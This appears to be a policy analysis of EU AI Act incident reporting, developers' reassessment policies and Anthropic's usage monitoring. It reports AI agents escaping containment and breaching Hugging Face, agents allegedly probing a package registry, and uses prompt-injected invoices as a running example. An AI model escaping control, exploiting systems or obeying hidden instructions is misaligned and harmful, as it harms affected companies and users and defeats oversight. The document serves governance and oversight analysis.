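The Code's wording is clearer, since it commits signatories, including OpenAI, to report incidents from a model's entire life. But the Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to the Act, so a developer could argue that the Code can't cover what the Act leaves out. The same argument could apply to cybersecurity breaches, for which the Code sets a five-day reporting deadline but which Article 3 does not list among the results that make an incident serious. Hugging Face lost no customer data, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, so a strict reader might question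 whether any of the harms in Article 3 had occurred.

The July incident was probably reportable, because a released model took part in a serious breach of a company's systems. An identical incident involving only unreleased models would be much harder to classify. Küsters suggests that the Commission settle the question through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. This seems sensible, because developers would otherwise have to decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

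### Near misses and small harms

OpenAI appears to have decided differently in less serious cases. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a collaborative German website for developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported that four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. In September, independent researchers published findings that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

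A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. ABC Color quotes a spokesman who was discussing the wiki in early September and confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The spokesman quoted by ABC Color may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, since he did not specify in the quoted remarks which incident the report concerned and declined to say when it had arrived.

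Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. That interpretation could well be legally correct, since it is not obvious that either website suffered any of the harms in Article 3. If so, the law does not require a developer to disclose that thousands of its agents are using a stranger's website in a way nobody intended. In both cases, the public learned of it from outsiders.

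The Code covers near misses but sets no deadline for reporting them. A developer can include them in its report on a serious incident, or they can oblige it to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6. Suppose the banks' fraud filters stop every payment that the poisoned invoices divert. The model has failed in the same way as if the thieves had succeeded, but nobody has lost money, so the developer has no serious incident to report. If it hears of the blocked payments and considers them material, it might reassess the model and send the AI Office the result some weeks later.

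*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of the more serious events, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The Hugging Face case supports the tracing proposal because the victim did not know whose model had attacked it.

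Attackers probably try prompt injection constantly, so if companies had to report every near miss, the AI Office would receive a form for each blocked attempt and learn little from most of them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose a better test: whether the information would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They would also let companies combine reports, and send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the event. A company could then send the AI Office one sentence about the poisoned invoices within days, and cover a thousand routine attempts in a table sent at regular intervals.

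Reporting rules may also miss harms that are small individually but large in total. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which concerns high-risk systems, for assuming that one system causes one event. It cites the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination. Commitment 9 has a related problem. The Code lets a developer combine several similar serious incidents in one report, but doesn't clarify whether many minor losses can add up to a serious one. For example, if 10,000 users of the assistant lose €40 each, no single loss looks serious, but the total is €400,000. If the losses are spread over ten products from ten companies, only the developer can add them up, and it has to hear of them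 first.

GovAI notes that the European rules also do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Signatories can take account of incidents with similar models only if they have heard about them. OpenAI's competitors could design new tests after the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of it. They could not have done so if the incident had been reported only to the AI Office.

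American states set a higher threshold for reporting. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California enacted SB 53 two months later, and it has applied since January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this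 demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet their threshold, and New York's shorter deadline would not have changed this because its definition is the same. The Code is broader, since it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

### What the AI Office asked developers

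Incident reports reach the AI Office one at a time and mostly after harm has occurred. In 2026 the AI Office also began asking how developers monitor their models in ordinary use. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it met the Signatory Taskforce, where the Code's signatories discuss how to implement the Code. The AI Office presented ways in which analysing a model's use after release can support post-market monitoring and the assessment of systemic risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A second account, CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* (2026), says this information could complement evaluations before release. This fits the reading of the Code in which monitoring adds to tests, though the presentation is not binding.

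In August, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives the date as Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the requests in a Euractiv article of 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). According to the article, the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week".

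The AI Office sent two sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with several of them. Virkkunen said these questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release. She did not name the recipients. The figure of 30 is for the copyright and training data questions only, so it doesn't show how many developers had to describe their monitoring.

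It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer. For models, however, Mondaq describes requests under Article 91 as legally binding and warns of fines for ignoring them. Euractiv also reports that companies had to answer, but says the Commission would send a second request to a company that didn't, and could fine it only after that.

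Article 101 of the Act lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine and does not mention a second request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also says that developers who fail to respond face fines. The developers therefore probably had a legal duty to answer in August, and the second request is probably a procedural step the Commission takes before fining developers for not responding.

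In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents, as Constantin (2026) also noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen again said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She had listed the same subjects in August, so Euronews may have been reporting on the same requests rather than a second round.

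No answer, finding or fine had become public by early December 2026. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. The AI Office has asked about monitoring, but outsiders cannot yet tell what it considers adequate.

### A complaint channel for downstream providers

Article 89(2) lets downstream providers, companies that build systems on another company's model, file a complaint with the AI Office if they believe the model's developer has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The Commission published a page and a form for these complaints on 31 July 2026, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) describes both in detail. The company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and include enough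 information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. It then signs the form and e-mails it.

The channel could matter for monitoring because the three articles include the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. If the start-up told the developer about the poisoned invoices and the developer did nothing, the start-up could send the AI Office its correspondence and logs. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead to an inquiry and further requests for information. The AI Office might then see evidence from an integration that the developer had left out of its own reports.

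Such complaints will probably be rare because the channel is not anonymous. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the developer can see the file when it defends itself, and the start-up depends on that developer for its product. There is a separate anonymous channel, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes it as a tool for people with a professional connection to the companies the AI Office supervises, such as engineers and contractors, so most customers probably could not use it.

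The complainant must also describe an infringement on the form, which is different from a fault in a model. Suppose a start-up discovers in testing that the model obeys hidden text on invoices. The developer and the AI Office would both want to know, but the start-up has no ground for a complaint unless it can argue that the developer has broken a rule. Otherwise, it can only write to the developer and hope that someone reads the message.

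## What developers' own safety policies say about reassessing a released model

A start-up that writes to a model developer about poisoned invoices cannot make the developer test the model again. The developer's response depends largely on its own safety policy, a published document in which it explains how it assesses the most serious risks from its models and when it will repeat the assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to reassess models they have already released, but neither company lists a customer's new product in its policy as a reason to do so.

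### The policies and their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, which the company defines as the most severe harms, such as existential threats. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

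In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. Much of the old text dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to it in announcing that the company's new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

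OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. OpenAI also uses it to comply with California's SB 53. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks, and it sets a lower threshold for harm by including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

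The bill-paying assistant would probably fall outside all three policies, because its worst case was a loss of €100 million. A better example is a laboratory company that connects a released model to robots so that it can plan and carry out biological experiments. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if, once connected to tools and equipment in this way, it could produce a biological threat without human help.

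### Anthropic's schedule

Anthropic reassesses released models mainly on a regular schedule, promising to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Each report covers all models publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, or group of similar models, Anthropic describes the evidence about what the model can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

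Between these reports, Anthropic must produce an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it discovers that a model used inside the company may pose significantly greater risks than those models. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish. Neither condition applies to a released model that stays the same while its surroundings change.

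Suppose the laboratory company connects its robots the day after the date a Risk Report covers. Anthropic can take 30 days to publish that report and six months to publish the next, so seven months could pass before a public analysis takes the robots into account. Even then, Anthropic need not have run new tests, because the policy requires the report to present evaluations and their results but does not specify how recent they must be. The report would cover a customer's integration under "additional relevant factors" if Anthropic knew of it and considered it material.

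How people use a model does matter elsewhere in Anthropic's policy, which sets capability or usage thresholds. One threshold concerns misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. Whether a system reaches it depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. Anthropic currently thinks this threshold is most relevant to AI companies' own use of their models, but expects that it may later apply to systems in government. A ministry could therefore move a model towards the threshold by relying on it more or giving it more access, even if the model's parameters stayed the same. Anthropic would have to discuss this in its next scheduled report, but the ministry's decision would not make that report due any sooner.

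Anthropic may still have a procedure for downstream integrations. It says it will use separate documents where the law requires more than its policy covers, and it has signed the Code, which makes changed integrations a trigger for reassessment.

### What counts as a change for OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework comes closer to covering the laboratory robots. It applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes OpenAI's earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI has to run its tests before it makes such a change. But the framework's examples are all things OpenAI does itself: allowing customers to fine-tune the model (train it further), publishing the weights and adding significant new features. When a customer connects robots to the model, its deployment conditions change in the ordinary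 sense of the term, but OpenAI has not deployed anything new. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, settles unclear cases.

OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. It promises to follow these advances and reassess its evaluations as needed. Oddly, though, its framework does not clearly commit it to running the improved tests on models that customers already use.

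A second trigger is "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected". Reports of successful misuse would be the obvious example. OpenAI will then check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group can use a fast track for urgent risks, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

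In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to updating its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a risk no longer holds. One of its examples is that "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The examples do not mention integrations into customers' systems, although the Code's trigger is not limited to the developer's systems. OpenAI could still treat the laboratory robots as a change in the model's use, or apply the general test, since the examples are only illustrations.

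OpenAI's public summary also leaves out part of the exception to the six-monthly update. In the Code, the exception depends on whether the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed, but the summary mentions only material changes in capabilities. Under that wording, OpenAI could skip the update after a customer connects the model to laboratory robots, because the model itself is no more capable than before. The summary cannot override the Code, which OpenAI has signed, but it suggests how OpenAI reads the Code.

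| Policy | Trigger after release | Kind of trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Does a customer's new integration count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Elapsed time | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Six months | Not as a trigger, though the report may discuss it |
| The same | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Gain in capability | The same | On release of the new model | No |
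| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" | New tools, features or access | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Before OpenAI makes the change | Unclear; all the examples are OpenAI's own changes |
| The same | "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected" | Observed misuse or failure | The same | None | Only if it exposes a failing safeguard |
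| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk" | New use or integration | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by OpenAI Ireland's board | None | Possibly, as a change in use |
| The same | "in the event of a serious incident" | Incident | The same | None | Only if it leads to an incident |
| The same | A decision on updating "once every six months" | Elapsed time | The same | Six months, with exceptions | Not if the model's capabilities are unchanged |

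### Where monitoring takes the place of something else

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow monitoring to replace refusals. OpenAI can argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because it refuses harmful requests, because monitors will catch malicious users before they do too much harm, or because only trustworthy people have access. One of these arguments can be enough. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry accept restrictions on a model's behaviour "and/or" quick detection of misuse, provided the developer makes a strong case that attackers could not easily get round these safeguards.

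A developer that relies on monitoring still has to test what the model can do, and must also test the monitoring itself. OpenAI suggests having testers pose as attackers to see how many of them the monitors miss, and measuring how quickly staff close a known loophole. OpenAI would also accept the absence of significant failures in past deployments as evidence that its models behave as intended.

OpenAI makes the strongest claim for monitoring in any of the three policies. It argues that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as election interference, "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring" rather than through evaluations before release. The argument has some merit. An influence operation may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts that one group publishes under many names. Testing a single reply can't reveal the operation, but a company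 that sees all the requests from a set of accounts might detect it.

A test cannot find the operation, but it could still measure how persuasive the model is, for instance by comparing volunteers' views on a tax before and after they discuss it with the model. OpenAI would then have some idea of how much an operation could achieve before anyone noticed it. Monitoring also works only where OpenAI can see the traffic. OpenAI has defined risk tiers for the other three categories but not for manipulation, so it is unclear what its monitors would have to find before it judged the risk unacceptable. In any case, the Code requires an assessment of manipulation before release.

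OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view of the gravest risks. Under its Preparedness Framework, it tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It writes that experience with released models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred. By OpenAI's criteria, waiting to see what happens after release would be a poor way to learn about any capability it tracks.

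### What the policies ask of downstream providers

OpenAI hopes to learn of incidents through automated monitoring, its employees, support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press. The laboratory company could fill in a form if one of its robots did something alarming. But all three policies only invite evidence from downstream providers. They could hardly require it, since a safety policy binds only the company that adopts it. A duty to disclose the use, report incidents or allow an inspection would have to be in the customer's contract.

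Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's safety policy. Anthropic could use this review to require notice before a partner gives the model new tools, although the policy does not mention such a condition. The requirement would also have little effect on a small company that signs no major contract.

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe extra checks for customers who want looser safeguards. In non-binding plans from October 2024, which remain on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) said it would vet these customers for how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use was. OpenAI lists identity checks and special usage policies for trusted customers among its possible safeguards. If the standard model refuses to discuss pathogens, the laboratory company has to explain its project to get an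 exception, but these checks give it no reason to do so if the model already does what it needs.

### What companies disclose about use

Companies publish little that would help outsiders judge whether this monitoring works. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models and practices. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. This third edition added indicators on usage data and monitoring. Training data, computing power, and the use of models after release and its economic impact were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

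IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Compared with 2024, Anthropic lost five points and Google six, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Part of the decline may be because Wan and colleagues changed the index's indicators and added companies. They also gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

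Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about post-release matters, such as their usage policies. This is only modest support for the Code. A usage policy lists the prohibited uses of a model, but it doesn't show outsiders how customers actually use it.

A low score also does not show that a company fails to monitor. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, but it missed the points for bug bounties and for its policy on retaining and deleting data. Its Responsible Scaling Policy refers to established bug bounty programmes, so it probably missed the bug bounty point more because of what it published than because of what it did. The data retention point is harder to interpret from outside. It matters because a company investigating a fault can look back only as far as its records go.

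### Reassessments of models already on the market

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already released, would sabotage people's work in pursuit of its own goals. Anthropic's policy at the time required such an analysis only for models above a certain threshold for automating AI research. The company judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write these reports for all clearly more capable successors.

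A gain in capability prompted this serious assessment of a released model, not anything that happened after release. Anthropic had planned it before releasing Opus 4.6. The company has since begun publishing Risk Reports, which reassess released models on a schedule.

OpenAI's most prominent reassessment of 2026 concerned Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and paused internal work on it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. By 1 September it had run further evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached that level. So OpenAI can reassess a model in less than four weeks when it is worried enough. But neither company's policy documents mention a case in which a customer's product led it to reopen the assessment of a released model,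 so there is little evidence that these triggers work for integrations.

### Fixed dates or discretion

Developers have a reasonable case against rigid triggers. The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late and defended the delay by saying it had led to better evaluations. It also found that the short interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic similarly argues against fixing a list of tests in advance, because its most accurate tests change often and the list would soon be out of date.

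When developers have discretion over when to reassess a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken its word. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" on safeguards because OpenAI mostly does not state how sure it must be that they work. The objection applies at least as well to the triggers for reassessment. If OpenAI never reassessed a model after the laboratory company connected its robots, it could reply that the change was not significant, or that the old report still reasonably applied, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Anthropic partly concedes this when it says that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

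It also matters whether anyone is responsible for noticing problems in released models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI's new monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and it adds about 20% in computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But even after an alert, the 2025 framework gives OpenAI no deadline for deciding whether a problem in a released model calls for reassessment.

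The developers' arguments mostly support freedom over how to test and enough time to do it well, but they don't support having no deadline. Anthropic could tell it was three days late only because it had set a deadline, and when three months proved too short, it lengthened the interval rather than dropping deadlines. Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its procedures roughly every year, and the reviewers can check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months. They would find it much harder to check whether OpenAI had responded to a "significant" change.

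Anthropic already gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A developer could set a similar deadline for integrations. When it learned that a customer had connected a model to laboratory equipment, it would have 30 days to decide whether to reassess the model and to record its reasons. It would be free to decide that the integration was harmless, but a reviewer could at least see that it had considered the risk. The developer would still have to find out about the integration, and it could rewrite a voluntary deadline. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, though Anthropic published each change.

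## What usage data shows about downstream integrations: Anthropic's studies

A developer can set itself a deadline for reassessing an integration only if it knows that the integration exists. It can look for integrations in the traffic on its own servers, but people send millions of messages a day, too many for any team to read. Many of the messages contain medical details or business secrets, and few customers would want a team to read them. Anthropic therefore has its models read the traffic and shows its analysts summaries of large groups of conversations.

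### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's first system of this kind. Suppose a nurse in Leeds asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to improve her application for a job at a named hospital. Clio processes the conversation in four steps:

1. A small model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out private details, so the answer might be "improve a job application". Clio also records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
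2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
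4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

The analyst sees only a group's title, such as "Improve CVs and job applications", its size, and its place in a hierarchy that runs from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. The analyst never sees the nurse's conversation itself. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

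Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's accuracy in two ways. Staff compared 200 real conversations with the model's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The team also had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second invented set about harmful subjects such as drug manufacture, the kind of conversation a safety team most wants to find. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

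An automated checker rated 5,000 real conversations for privacy at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

### A spam network that no single request revealed

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A shop owner might send the same request, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to an automated spam network, and removed them. A test before release could hardly have exposed the network, because Claude's answer to each request was unobjectionable. OpenAI relies on the same kind of pattern when it argues that monitoring is better suited than testing to dealing with influence operations.

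However, Anthropic caught the network with a version of Clio that has fewer privacy protections than the one that produces summaries safe to show widely. Tamkin and colleagues explain that, for safety work, the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets authorised staff trace a group back to individual accounts.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its other safeguards and found that its automated filters had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, the company ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use sessions because it did not expect its tests to have covered every risk. It says the results helped it refine its safety measures, but does not name a specific fault they revealed.

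Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for rare events, because a single extreme case doesn't form a group. Their published results also exclude all business customers, including API users. Anthropic ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations but kept those results internal.

### Anthropic Insights and the outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company reported on a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the data to study their own questions. Each team received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied.

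The pilot also showed that the groups depend heavily on how a researcher words a question. A bad question is hard to detect when nobody is allowed to read the conversations behind the answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even where there was none worth mentioning. Anthropic therefore warns researchers not to use the group descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. It adds that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, not to judgements about how a model behaved.

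Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Separately, it used an interviewing tool to ask almost 81,000 people in 159 countries how AI had affected them, which a log of requests can't show. But the pilot, like the 2024 results, left out business and API customers, so it doesn't cover the products that other companies build.

### A million tool calls

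Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) does cover API customers. The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool by the model is a tool call.

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude read each call along with the customer's instructions and the preceding conversation, then rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy was low if the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions and high if it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group. Because it set no fixed criteria for each score, it treats the ratings as a way to compare actions,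 not as precise measurements.

Most of the actions were low-risk, and nearly half were in software engineering. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classified 73% as having some human involvement and only 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The riskier groups were more varied. One, with an average risk of 6.0, was attempts to hide code that steals access keys, though Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests. In another, agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8), and in a third they retrieved patients' medical records (4.4). A customer connecting a model to laboratory equipment is therefore a plausible example, even if some of these calls were simulations. Claude also detected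 human involvement less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, because it runs that product. A turn lasts until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical turn took about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The increase in long turns did not jump with each new model, which suggests to Anthropic that more capable models were not the only cause.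 A test before release could not have measured this change, since it depends partly on how people's habits develop over months.

The API figures need more careful interpretation because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, which gives more weight to agents that take many steps. If every task took 125 calls and ended in one irreversible payment, only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, even though every task would include one.

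The 73% figure could be too high or too low. Anthropic calls it an upper bound because, when it checked Claude's ratings, it found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic also acknowledges that customers may have people check the results later, where it can't see them do so. If many do, the true share of actions with some human oversight could be higher than 73%.

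### Why a log of requests is not a picture of an integration

Anthropic acknowledges that it sees little of its API customers' systems. It can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so it can study individual actions but can't reconstruct what an agent did over time. It also doesn't know whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to draft discharge letters. In one, a doctor reads and signs every letter. In the other, the software sends each letter straight to the patient. Unless the instructions to the model mention the next step, the developer receives much the same text from both and can't tell which hospital is taking the greater risk. The developer also can't see whether a patient took the dose that the model wrote. Permissions can be hidden too. The developer may see in the log that an agent tried to pay a €5,000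 invoice, but not that the account behind it has a €500 limit.

The study's privacy rules remove still more, because Anthropic leaves out any group of actions that comes from too few customers. The start-up with the bill-paying assistant has 200,000 users but counts as only one API customer. If no other companies use agents to pay household bills, its payments could be missing from the published results. Anthropic's safety staff work without these minimums and might still find the assistant, but an outside researcher who relied on the study would not.

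Anthropic concludes that pre-release testing alone would not have produced many of its findings. That seems right, but the findings mostly concern how much freedom people give to agents. Anthropic does not identify a fault in any customer's integration or report reassessing a model. The study is most directly useful for deciding which tools and industries the next tests should cover, and the AI Office has taken an interest in usage analysis as a complement to such tests.

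### What reaches the developer by each route

How long a developer keeps its records matters as much as what they contain. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law (Anthropic, *How long do you store my organization's data?*). OpenAI keeps API logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer, according to company documentation quoted in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026). If a hospital discovers in October that letters from August contained wrong doses, the developer will usually have deleted the requests that produced them.

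Some customers have a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company stores none of these customers' data after returning a response, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that look for misuse, so it may know that a request looked dangerous but no longer be able to read it.

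Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required data retention for what it calls Mythos-class models and for any future models it designates as similarly capable. Customers with zero data retention have to turn retention on wherever they want to use these models. The rule also applies to customers who use Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The terms for all other models did not change.

| Route | What the developer can observe | What it can look back at | Source |
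|---|---|---|---|
| Own product | Whole sessions, including users' approvals and interruptions | Inputs and outputs on consumer plans; on business plans, chats for as long as the customer's settings allow | Anthropic on Claude Code; Anthropic on consumer plans; Anthropic on business plans |
| Direct API | Separate requests, with the customer's instructions, the conversation so far and the tool calls | Normally up to 30 days | Anthropic; OpenAI, as quoted by Physea Labs |
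| API without data retention | The same requests, but only while it processes them | Classifier results; content only for legal reasons or to combat misuse | Anthropic on storage; Anthropic on classifiers |
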